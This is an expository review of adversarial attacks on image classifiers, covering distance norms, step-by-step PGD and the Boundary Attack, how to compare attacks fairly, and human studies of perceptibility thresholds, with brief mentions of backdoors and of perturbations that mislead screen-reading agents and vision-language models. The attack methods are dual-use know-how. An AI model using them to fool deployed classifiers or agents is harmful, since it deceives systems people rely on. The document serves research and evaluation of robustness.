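# Comparing adversarial attacks at a fixed perceptibility threshold: steps, queries and distance per step

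## Adversarial attacks and the three quantities used to compare them

An adversarial attack slightly changes an input to a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example and its value-by-value difference from the original the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the period, labelled correctly, and for each one computed a barely visible perturbation that made AlexNet label it "ostrich". The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of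 them correctly classified, while a computed perturbation with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread left none. Attacks differ in how they search for a direction that causes errors.

The literature has no single definition of an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broad one, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. The paper lists five rules that an attacker might have to obey, and only one of them is that nobody can tell the perturbed input from the original. For example, someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture visibly, because the viewers don't mind.

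A narrower definition is more useful for comparing attacks because it includes a distance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls x′ an adversarial example for an original input x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′, where D is a distance measure and ε is a small number. The number ε is the distance budget, the largest distance the attacker may use. The definition doesn't require changes within ε to be invisible to people, so a perceptibility threshold has to come from tests with human observers. Gilmer and colleagues remarked in 2018 that newer papers usually used perturbations large enough to see.

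The searches an attacker can run depend on what the attacker knows about the model. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker can submit inputs but otherwise knows little or nothing about it. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Full knowledge matters here chiefly because it lets the attacker compute the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the gradient gives, for every value in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. A white-box attacker can therefore find which way to change every value with a single gradient computation.

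A black-box attacker submits inputs, called queries, and sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores, with a probability for each class, or just the winning label. An attacker who gets scores can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. If the model returns only the label, nearly every small change leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker learns something only close to the boundary where it flips. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, call attacks that need scores "score-based" and attacks that need only the label "decision-based".

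### Distance and its scale

A digital image is a list of n numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. Write δᵢ for the change in the i-th number. Four measures are in common use for turning the whole list of changes into one distance:

- L0 = the number of positions i at which δᵢ ≠ 0
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

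L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2 of a general formula, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and L∞ is the limit of that formula as p grows. L0 is named the same way but simply counts the values that changed. A limit on L∞ caps the change in each value but lets any number of values change. A limit on L0 caps only the number of values that change.

These definitions can still cause confusion. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count pixels in L0, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values change. They state every distance on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, while image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose an attack changes every value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a popular budget. The table gives the size of this change under several measures, for two common image sizes.

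| Measure (pixel values from 0 to 1) | 32×32 colour image | 299×299 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| L0, counting values | 3,072 | 268,203 |
| L0, counting pixels | 1,024 | 89,401 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 8,414 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 16.2 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared change | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

The L2 figures are 8/255 multiplied by √3,072 and by √268,203. An L2 distance of 1.74 corresponds to a change of eight levels everywhere on the small image, but less than one level if spread evenly over the large one. Turning a single black pixel white produces almost the same distance (√3, or 1.73). Interpreting a distance therefore requires knowing the norm, the image size and the pixel scale.

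Papers measure the size of a perturbation in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root of the mean squared change, which does not grow with image size. Their figure of 0.058 for one digit classifier corresponds to an L2 distance of 1.62 on the 784-pixel digits they used. Brendel and colleagues reported the mean squared change without the root. The software library *Foolbox* (2017) also has a mean squared distance, but it first divides each value by the allowed pixel range, so the result is the same whether pixels are scaled 0–1 or 0–255. A single paper may also use two scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives its L∞ budget as 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for handwritten digits and as 8 on the 0–255 scale for small colour photographs. On a common scale, the budget for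 digits is nearly ten times as large as the one for photographs.

None of these measures is presented as tracking what people see. Carlini and Wagner said that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgement of similarity, and they used the Lp norms because earlier work had used them.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks

An attacker wants an image that the model misclassifies but that stays close to the original. These goals conflict because a smaller perturbation makes misclassification harder. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem as jointly minimising the size of the perturbation and a loss that falls as the model becomes more confidently wrong. There are two standard ways to handle this trade-off.

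A fixed-budget attack turns the distance into a rule. It looks for the image with the greatest classification loss among all images within ε of the original, and whether it ends at a distance of 0.5ε or exactly ε makes no difference. A minimum-distance attack turns the misclassification into the rule and looks for the misclassified image nearest the original. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, state the pair as equations:

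- fixed budget: maximise J(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε
- minimum distance: minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ over all x′ that the model misclassifies

Here J is the loss, y the correct label and ‖·‖ₚ the chosen norm. No one can solve either problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so every practical attack is an approximation and can fail where a better one would succeed. Szegedy and colleagues started with the minimum-distance problem and approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of distance and loss, searching for the weight that gave the closest misclassified image.

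Results from either formulation can be converted to the other. Dong and colleagues obtained minimum distances from fixed-budget attacks by running each attack repeatedly with different values of ε and keeping the smallest one that worked. Converting in the other direction requires no further runs. Once a minimum-distance attack has found a distance for every test image, its success rate at any budget is the share of images whose distance falls below that budget.

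### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. In the L∞ version the rule for one step is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the candidate image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π stands for the projection, which pulls the result back inside the budget. With the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, ε is 8 levels and α is 2. A run then goes as follows.

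1. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. A value that is 100 in the original might start at 103.
2. It runs the candidate through the model and computes the gradient.
3. It keeps only the sign of the gradient for each value, plus or minus, and discards the magnitude. Every value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the same amount.
4. It moves each value two levels in the direction that raises the loss. If the sign stays positive, the example value goes from 103 to 105, then to 107, then to 109.
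5. It projects. The value may not lie more than 8 from 100, so 109 becomes 108. The attack also keeps all values within the legal range of 0 to 255.
6. It repeats from the second point until it has used its allotted number of steps.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε from the original image. Taking several small steps instead lets an attack recompute the gradient at each new position and adjust its direction as the gradient changes. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a network they had trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unchanged CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps, all with the same budget of 8 levels.

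Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes this conjecture in its account of the method. The conjecture seems somewhat too strong for PGD with an ordinary fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on a scale where an attack gets 100 if, on every image, it matches the smallest distance found by any attack in their collection. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 models, PGD scored 93.2, while a later variant that adapts its step size and targets several wrong classes one after another scored 97.6 with fewer computations.

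The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues works in the opposite direction and needs only the model's labels. It starts from an image of random noise that the model already misclassifies. At each step it tries a small random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small move towards the original, and it accepts the result only if the model still misclassifies it. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them keep the wrong label. The image therefore stays misclassified throughout, while its distance to the original shrinks until it looks like the original photograph.

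### Success, distance and cost

PGD searches for a misclassified image within a fixed distance of the original, while the Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original. A run of either attack yields the same three quantities: a success rate, a distance and an amount of work. The success rate is the share of test images for which the attack finds a misclassified image within the stated limits. The distance is the size of the perturbation under a stated norm, usually summarised by its median over the test images. The amount of work is counted in steps, passes through the model or queries, and these counts can differ widely for the same run.

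The user may fix some of the three quantities before running an attack. In PGD, the user sets the distance budget and the number of steps, then measures the success rate. The Boundary Attack succeeds on every image for which it finds a starting point, so a 100% success rate with no limit on distance gives almost no information about its performance. The more important measure is how much it has reduced the distance after a given number of queries.

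Two attacks can be ranked on one of the three quantities only if the other two are equal or at least reported. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, twenty steps of PGD found more misclassified images than one step of FGSM at the same ε, but this doesn't show which attack is more effective per step. Restarts also add steps. On handwritten digits, one run of 40 steps left their network with 93.2% accuracy, and twenty runs of 100 steps each, 2,000 steps in all, reduced it to 89.3%.

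Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with two white-box minimum-distance attacks, DeepFool and the attack of Carlini and Wagner, on ResNet-50, a classifier for ordinary photographs. The attacks reached similar distances but needed very different amounts of computation, which they measured by counting forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

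| Attack on ResNet-50 | Access | Median mean squared change | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | white-box | 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | white-box | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | label only | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |

The largest of these distances is about three times the smallest in mean square, or 1.7 times in L2, while the largest number of passes is some 27,000 times the smallest. The Boundary Attack ranks second of three by distance, ahead of a well-known white-box attack. It looks far worse by number of passes, but that comparison is unfair because the attack works with far less information and Brendel and colleagues ran it until it converged, long after the perturbation had become almost imperceptible.

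The conditions of the run must also match. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack may produce any wrong label. On VGG-19, another photograph classifier, the Boundary Attack needed a median L2 distance nearly six times as large for a targeted result as for an untargeted one. The success rate also depends on how researchers count images. Dong and colleagues count only images that the model originally classified correctly, while Cinà and colleagues count all test images and treat those already misclassified as successes at distance zero. For the twenty-step PGD run on CIFAR-10, the first method gives a success rate of about 47.5% and the second 54.2%.

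Researchers who want to rank attacks therefore hold constant either the number of steps, passes or queries, or the perturbation distance. In the first design, they compare how small a perturbation each attack reaches, or how often it succeeds within a given budget. Cinà and colleagues, for example, allow every attack 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward and backward passes. In the second design, they set the maximum distance ε, ideally at the threshold below which people cannot reliably see the change, and count the steps or queries each attack needs to find a misclassified image within that distance. Dong and colleagues argue for such a count from the defender's side, since a model that withstands an attack for 100 iterations has resisted better than one that withstands it for 10, even if both end with zero accuracy.

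## How a perceptibility threshold is measured with human observers

An observer who looks at the same faint perturbation many times will notice it on some trials and miss it on others, and the share of trials on which they notice it rises gradually with the size of the perturbation. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, describes this rise with a psychometric function, a curve of the detection rate against the strength of the stimulus. For an adversarial image, the strength is its distance from the original. The curve has no sudden jump from unseen to seen, so researchers have to choose which point on it to use as the perceptibility threshold.

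### Forced choice and the 75% point

The obvious way to draw the curve is to ask observers whether they see a change, but then the answers depend on how readily each person says yes. A forced-choice test largely avoids this. On each trial the observer sees the original and the perturbed image in random order and must pick the perturbed one. Someone who sees no difference has to guess and will be right half the time, so the curve starts at 50% and not at zero. A simple model of the score is

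P(d) = g + (1 − g) · s(d)

where P(d) is the share of correct answers at distance d, g is the chance level, and s(d) is the probability that the observer really sees the change. With two images g is 0.5. An observer who sees the change on half the trials and guesses on the rest scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, which is why 75% is the usual threshold for two-way choices. The halfway point is 67% with three options and 55% with ten.

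*Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to define the just-noticeable difference, or JND. In image compression research, two images are conventionally one JND apart if 75% of the votes in two-way comparisons go to one of them. The JND can also be defined for a single person and picture, as the smallest distortion that the person can perceive in it. This varies from person to person, so the paper also uses the share of people who notice nothing at a given distortion. A distance at which a typical observer gets 75% of choices right is therefore a different threshold from one at which 75% of observers notice nothing, and a paper that reports "the JND" should state which definition it uses.

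Measuring the whole curve takes many trials at each distance, so several methods save time by estimating only the threshold. In the method of limits, the experimenter raises the distortion in steps until the observer notices a difference. A binary search halves the remaining range after each answer. Since one mistaken answer can eliminate the half that contains the threshold, a relaxed version keeps three quarters of the range each time. In an adjustment method, the observer moves a slider and stops at the first visible change. In a pilot study with a little over 14 participants, Lin and colleagues found that adjustment gave results comparable to the relaxed binary search and was 1.5 to 2 times as fast. They then used adjustment with 503 online workers and 1,008 photographs, and collected an average of 42 thresholds per photograph. However, a slider position can't be right or wrong, so the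 result again depends on what each person is willing to count as visible.

Some forced-choice tests let the observer opt out. The interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows a perturbed image with a button for each of ten classes and one marked "Cannot tell", so that lucky guesses aren't counted as recognition. This tests whether people can still recognise the object, which they often can long after the perturbation has become obvious.

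### What a score near chance can show

Suppose observers judge 100 pairs and correctly pick the perturbed image 58 times. Guessing would produce 58 or more correct answers with a probability of 0.067, so the experimenter can't rule it out at the usual significance level of 0.05. If observers were instead right on 580 of 1,000 pairs, the rate would be the same, but guessing would produce a score at least that high less than once in a million experiments. A small study could therefore class a perturbation as undetectable when a larger one would show that observers can detect it.

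The smaller result is weak evidence for or against detection. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68% correct, so under the simple model the observers may have seen the change on anywhere from none to about a third of the trials. For 580 correct out of 1,000, the interval is 55% to 61%, which corresponds to seeing the change on 10% to 22% of trials. The larger experiment therefore shows that people sometimes detect the perturbation and that it is well below the 75% threshold.

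A researcher who wants to claim that a change is invisible needs an equivalence test. The researcher sets in advance the largest detection rate that would count as practically none, then checks whether the data rule out a higher rate. The limit could be 60% correct, for example, which is the expected score of someone who sees the change on a fifth of the trials and guesses on the rest.

| Correct answers | Probability of a score at least this high if observers guess | Probability of a score at most this high if the true rate is 60% | Result |
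|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.54 | 0.03 | Below the bound; no detection shown |
| 58 of 100 | 0.067 | 0.38 | Neither shown |
| 540 of 1,000 | 0.006 | below 0.001 | Below the bound, although some detection shown |
| 580 of 1,000 | below 0.000001 | 0.10 | Detection shown; may exceed the bound |

A large study can show both that observers do better than guessing and that they do so by very little, as in the result for 540 of 1,000. Whether this counts as invisible depends on the bound, so a researcher who chose the bound after seeing the data could get either answer. A stricter bound also requires more trials. With a bound of 55%, even 50 correct answers out of 100 would fail the test. These calculations treat every trial as independent. If ten people each judge a hundred images, each person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

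*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a user study in which participants looked at face photographs with perturbations of up to 4, 8 or 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale and made a three-way choice. Guessing would give the right answer 33% of the time. At 4 levels participants were right 35% of the time, and the paper concludes that the perturbations are "visually indistinguishable in practice". That may well be true, but a score near chance supports the conclusion only if the data also rule out a larger detection rate. The low spread among participants, which the paper cites as further support, doesn't rule one out.

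Observers can also score at chance because they aren't paying attention. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) first tried to run their study of attack visibility on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They collected 200 questionnaires, each including two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones as controls. The workers called both kinds of pair different about half the time. Without these controls, the researchers could have mistaken careless answers for evidence that the attacks were invisible.

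### False alarms in yes-or-no tests

Many papers on attacks use a simpler test in which participants look at one image at a time and label it original or modified. Such a test has no fixed chance level. Someone who answers "modified" to 40% of all images, whatever they contain, will "detect" 40% of the adversarial ones. The detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unmodified images that participants call modified. Psychophysicists often combine the two into a measure of sensitivity:

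d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of image apart has a d′ of zero, however often they answer "modified".

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a test of this kind in which eight participants judged 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. They accepted 91.5% of the clean images as original, compared with 57.0% for DiffAttack, the least visible attack, and between 11.5% and 19.2% for the other three. They called 43% of DiffAttack's images modified but only 8.5% of the clean ones, so they detected the attack quite often. DiffAttack would seem undetectable if its acceptance rate were compared with 50%, which the paper gives as the chance level, but the proper comparison is with the rate for clean images. The paper describes the study as a directional signal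 because it is so small.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) used equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. Participants labelled 42% of the perturbed images correctly at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. They also made more mistakes on clean images at the smaller budget, so their ability to tell the two apart fell by more than the detection rate alone shows. In another test in the same paper, ten participants had to pick the 20 most perturbed images out of 40. They were told that exactly half were perturbed, but all 40 were. They picked 84% of one attack's images, 54% of another's and about 30% of each of the remaining two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these rates must average 50%, so they can be used to rank the attacks but not to place any of them above or below a threshold.

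### How the viewing procedure moves the threshold

Lin and colleagues stress that a JND depends on the display, the viewing distance, the surroundings and how the images are presented. Observers comparing two images side by side have to look back and forth and remember details. In a flicker test, the original and the distorted image alternate in the same place, eight times a second in their study, so that any difference appears as flicker. Observers in the pilot study were about twice as sensitive in the flicker test as in a side-by-side comparison, but the pilot used few people and compressed photographs, so the factor may differ for adversarial noise. If it did hold, a threshold of 8 levels measured side by side would be about 4 levels under flicker.

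Knowing where to look may matter even more. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes an attack that places a low-contrast perturbation at the top of a mobile app's screen. None of the 186 people who looked at screenshots noticed it at first, though some complained about a missing back button or an odd layout. After the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could see it only by raising the brightness or zooming in. The remaining 41% or so could see it without either, compared with none before they were told. At sixfold magnification, 35.5% still reported seeing nothing. Another nine people used the app on their own phones. None noticed anything until the researchers pointed it out, and then two could faintly make out the text.

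Viewing time and magnification also vary widely between studies. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each image for two seconds on a 27-inch monitor, then had ten seconds to rate its artefacts from 1 to 5. Such ratings can show which of several attacks is more conspicuous at a glance, but not what an observer would notice with more time. The interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges 32×32 images to 256×256 without smoothing, so each original pixel becomes an 8×8 block of screen pixels. This should make a change to a single pixel easier to see than at the original size.

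The largest body of evidence on whether observers should see the original comes from Liu and colleagues. After giving up on Mechanical Turk, they recruited computer science students at three universities and collected 30,369 annotations in 1,526 questionnaires. They tested 20 attacks on six image collections. Ten of the attacks were adversarial examples in the sense used here, and the other ten were backdoor attacks, which train a model to react to a planted trigger such as a small black-and-white square. Each questionnaire had 20 items and followed one of three designs: participants compared each image with its original, saw three unmodified samples from the same collection for reference, or saw only the images they had to judge.

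| What participants could compare with | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Three samples from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

The d′ values are only approximate because they are calculated from average rates that pool very different attacks, but they do change the interpretation of the study. The detection rate was higher without reference samples, and Liu and colleagues took this as grounds to reject the claim that adversarial images easily go unnoticed by people who don't know the dataset. But the false-alarm rate also nearly doubled. Participants without references seem to have become more suspicious of every image and slightly worse at separating modified from unmodified ones.

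Some changes are hard to see without the original for comparison. Participants detected a backdoor attack that applies an Instagram colour filter in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 33% to 39% of cases without the original, because a filtered photograph looks normal on its own. The difference was smaller for the adversarial attacks that spread noise over the whole image, with an average detection rate of 62.0% next to the original and 49.4% with reference samples only. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack was the hardest of all 20 attacks to see next to the original, with a detection rate of 23.3%.

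The visibility of noise also depended on image content. Noise was less visible in large, complex photographs than on synthetic digits with clean backgrounds. False alarms stayed below 5.5% for ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, but reached 48.8% for coloured digits when participants had no references, because the unmodified digits already looked odd. A threshold measured on one collection therefore may not hold for another, even under the same viewing conditions.

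### An equivalence test on six attacks

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) built a complete protocol around an equivalence test and applied it to six unrestricted attacks, which have no distance budget. Three of the attacks change an image's colours. The other three use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. Because no norm limits these changes, only observers can establish whether they are invisible.

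Participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and received a base rate of £9 an hour. To qualify, they had to read five colour-blindness test plates without a mistake and identify the modified image in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, each participant rated 106 images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were unmodified, fifty came from a single attack, and six were attention checks, which showed either a grossly distorted picture or a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who failed two or more attention checks. Of 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 supplied usable ratings. Across all six experiments, 346 participants supplied 34,600 usable ratings.

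Fazlija and colleagues treated the mean ratings of unmodified and modified images as equivalent if the gap between them, Δ, was between −0.2 and +0.2. An attack counted as imperceptible only if one test rejected the possibility that Δ was below −0.2 and another rejected the possibility that it was above +0.2. To choose the bound, they drew millions of random subsets of participants from the first three experiments and measured how much the mean rating of unmodified images varied between subsets. The bound therefore reflects the noise in the ratings more than a judgment about how large a gap would matter in practice. They fixed it in advance only for the last three experiments.

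The table gives the results along with ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images and that Fazlija and colleagues tried as a substitute for human observers. Success is the share of the 2,966 ImageNet photographs on which the attack fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Type | Success | People: unmodified | People: modified | Gap | GPT-4o: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
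| cAdv | colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. That alone doesn't prove a difference, but the p-value for the upper bound was 1.000 in every experiment, so the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been highly significant. The smallest gap was more than five times the bound, so choosing the bound late for the first three attacks didn't affect the outcome.

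Participants were also less confident that unmodified photographs were real when these appeared among images from AdvPP or ACA, and they took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. A mean rating for modified images is therefore hard to interpret without the rating for unmodified images in the same experiment. For example, SemanticAdv, which shifts hue and saturation, had a better mean rating than ACA, but ACA had the smaller gap between modified and unmodified images.

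The choice of classifier probably made the attacks more visible. Fazlija and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 4 levels, and attacks may need larger changes to fool such a model. They give this as one reason some of the attacks looked worse than in the papers that introduced them, and add that those papers may have picked flattering examples. Their finding that these attacks were visible therefore applies only to the settings and model they tested.

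GPT-4o recognised unmodified photographs well, with a mean rating of 1.81, and gave clearly negative ratings to the four attacks that people found most obvious or nearly so. But it rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than modified and gave only 29% of them a negative rating, although people on average judged them modified. It also missed many of ACA's images, giving 61% a negative rating. Rating 2,966 images with the model would have cost about $4.90, against roughly $293 for a study with people. Researchers could skip the human study if GPT-4o rates an attack negatively, but a positive rating wouldn't establish that the attack is invisible, since the model failed on the least visible of the six. Automatic image-quality measures did worse than GPT-4o. A combined score from eight of them ranked Natural Color Fool best, although it had the largest gap in human ratings.

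### Thresholds chosen by eye or by convention

Most papers on attacks choose a limit without running such tests. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, set theirs by looking at examples. While testing a defence that prevents some of a network's weights from becoming negative, they noticed that attacks on small images often succeeded by making the picture unrecognisable. They therefore counted any attack with an L1 distance above 60 as a failure. In their examples, a truck at a distance of 10 is clearly still a truck, an object at 400 is beyond recognition, and at 1,000 nothing of the image is left. They say that a distance of 60 allows visible changes and is at the edge of what they could still recognise. A perceptibility threshold would therefore have to be lower than this limit, which is based on recognisability.

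An L1 distance of 60 also allows a larger change per value in images with fewer values. The distances must refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, because on the 0 to 255 scale a distance of 1,000 would change each value of a small colour image by an average of only a third of a level. A distance of 60 then allows an average change of 5 levels per value on a 32×32 colour photograph but almost 20 on a 784-pixel digit, and Fleshman and colleagues used the same cut-off for both. On the photographs, it would exclude a perturbation that changes every value by 8 levels, which many researchers treat as small, because its L1 distance is 96.

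*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses a more careful version of choosing by eye. Six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote which budgets counted as imperceptible. They settled on 16 levels for L∞, 2 for L2 and 20 for L1. Six opinions are better than one, but a majority vote doesn't give a detection rate, and a budget can pass as imperceptible even if two of the experts saw the change clearly.

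The budget of 8 levels, usually written 8/255, is popular because researchers keep reusing it. Mądry and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and Liu and colleagues adopted it in 2022 as the default for every attack that needs a budget. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) calls 16/255 a standard budget for the same kinds of attack. Researchers who test several budgets tend to choose from 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. These powers of two are convenient for values stored in eight bits, but human thresholds are unlikely to fall on them for digits, faces and street scenes alike.

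Some recent papers use these budgets without claiming that people can't see the perturbations. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its perturbations of up to 8 levels as small but visible on close inspection in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations of 8, 16 and 32 levels imperceptible. Its evidence consists of automatic similarity scores such as LPIPS, a learned measure of image distance, and the paper notes that a low score doesn't show that a perturbation is below a visibility threshold.

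The human studies suggest that 8 levels is often above the threshold when the original is available. In the three-way test on faces in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, participants were right 60.8% of the time at 8 levels, close to the 67% that is halfway between chance and a perfect score. In the side-by-side comparisons of Liu and colleagues, nine adversarial attacks with noise over the whole image had an average detection rate of 62.0%. Excluding the Carlini and Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget, the average was about 67%, and most of the remaining eight attacks used a budget of 8 levels. Changes are harder to detect when observers see only a single image, as the 27.4% detection rate for M-Attack-V2 at the same budget indicates. Researchers comparing attacks at a perceptibility threshold would therefore have to measure it for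 their own images and viewing conditions, and for side-by-side comparisons it is likely to be below 8 levels.

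## Whether equal distance means equal visibility

A researcher who measures a threshold for one attack's noise and applies it to other attacks assumes that perturbations of equal distance are equally visible. This assumption is common and mostly untested. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured perturbations with Lp norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed, without giving evidence, that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

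### A test that works without knowing the threshold

If a norm matches perception, each image has a distance r such that people notice every change of size r or more, whatever its pattern, and no smaller change. All just-noticeable versions of an image therefore lie at the same distance from it. Researchers can test this without knowing r by increasing two different changes to the same image until people just notice each one, then calculating both distances. If the distances differ, the norm doesn't match perception.

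The same idea can rule out every norm at once. If a change moves s values by a levels each and leaves the others alone, its Lp norm is

a · s^(1/p)

For any p above zero, two changes with the same s have the same norm only if they also have the same a. If people start to notice one at a smaller a than the other, no choice of p can equalize the distances at which they become noticeable.

Sen and colleagues ran this test on photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all three of which often appear in research on attacks. Each was 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 values. They changed each photograph in ten ways, which they called directions. Eight artificial directions moved a chosen set of values by the same number of levels, up if the value was below 128 and down otherwise. The sets ranged from a single red value to the whole image, and included scattered pixels, centred rectangles and the area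 around the animal's eyes. For the other two directions, the researchers scaled up or down the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produced against Inception V3, an image classifier.

In a version of the adjustment method, participants started from the original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change until they just noticed it. They could step back at any time, and could give up if they saw nothing after 128 steps of an artificial change. Four of the 34 trials were checks in which the image stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. Anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 on any check was excluded, which left 42 of the 68 people enrolled.

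The table compares pairs of changes at the point where the median participant noticed them.

| Photograph | First change | Second change | Measure | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | PGD | whole image, uniform | L2 | 1,049 | 4,402 |
| Panda | FGSM | 96 random pixels | L1 | 1,068,581 | 8,928 |
| Cat | 8×12 rectangle | 101×101 rectangle | L∞ | 35 | 12 |
| Cat | 288 random red values | 288 red values around the eyes | levels per value | 62 | 37 |
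| Panda | 288 random red values | all 3 colours of 96 random pixels | levels per value | 57.5 | 31 |
| Panda | 101×101 rectangle | whole image, uniform | levels per value | 6 | 9.5 |

All distances are on the 0 to 255 scale, and every difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The first three rows are evidence against using L2, L1 and L∞, respectively, to measure visibility. The next two are evidence against every norm, since both changes in each pair alter 288 values. People noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than the same number of changes at random places, but a norm doesn't depend on where the changes are. In the last row, the change to the whole image alters nearly nine times as many values as the rectangle, so at equal strength it has the larger norm for any finite p. Yet people needed a stronger change to notice it. Sen and colleagues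 suggest that the edge of the rectangle stood out against the black-and-white panda.

Comparing PGD with a uniform change is closer to comparing two attacks, because both cover the whole image. The uniform change moved each value 8.5 levels towards the middle of the range, which slightly lowers the contrast. PGD's noise became noticeable at less than a quarter of the uniform change's L2 distance.

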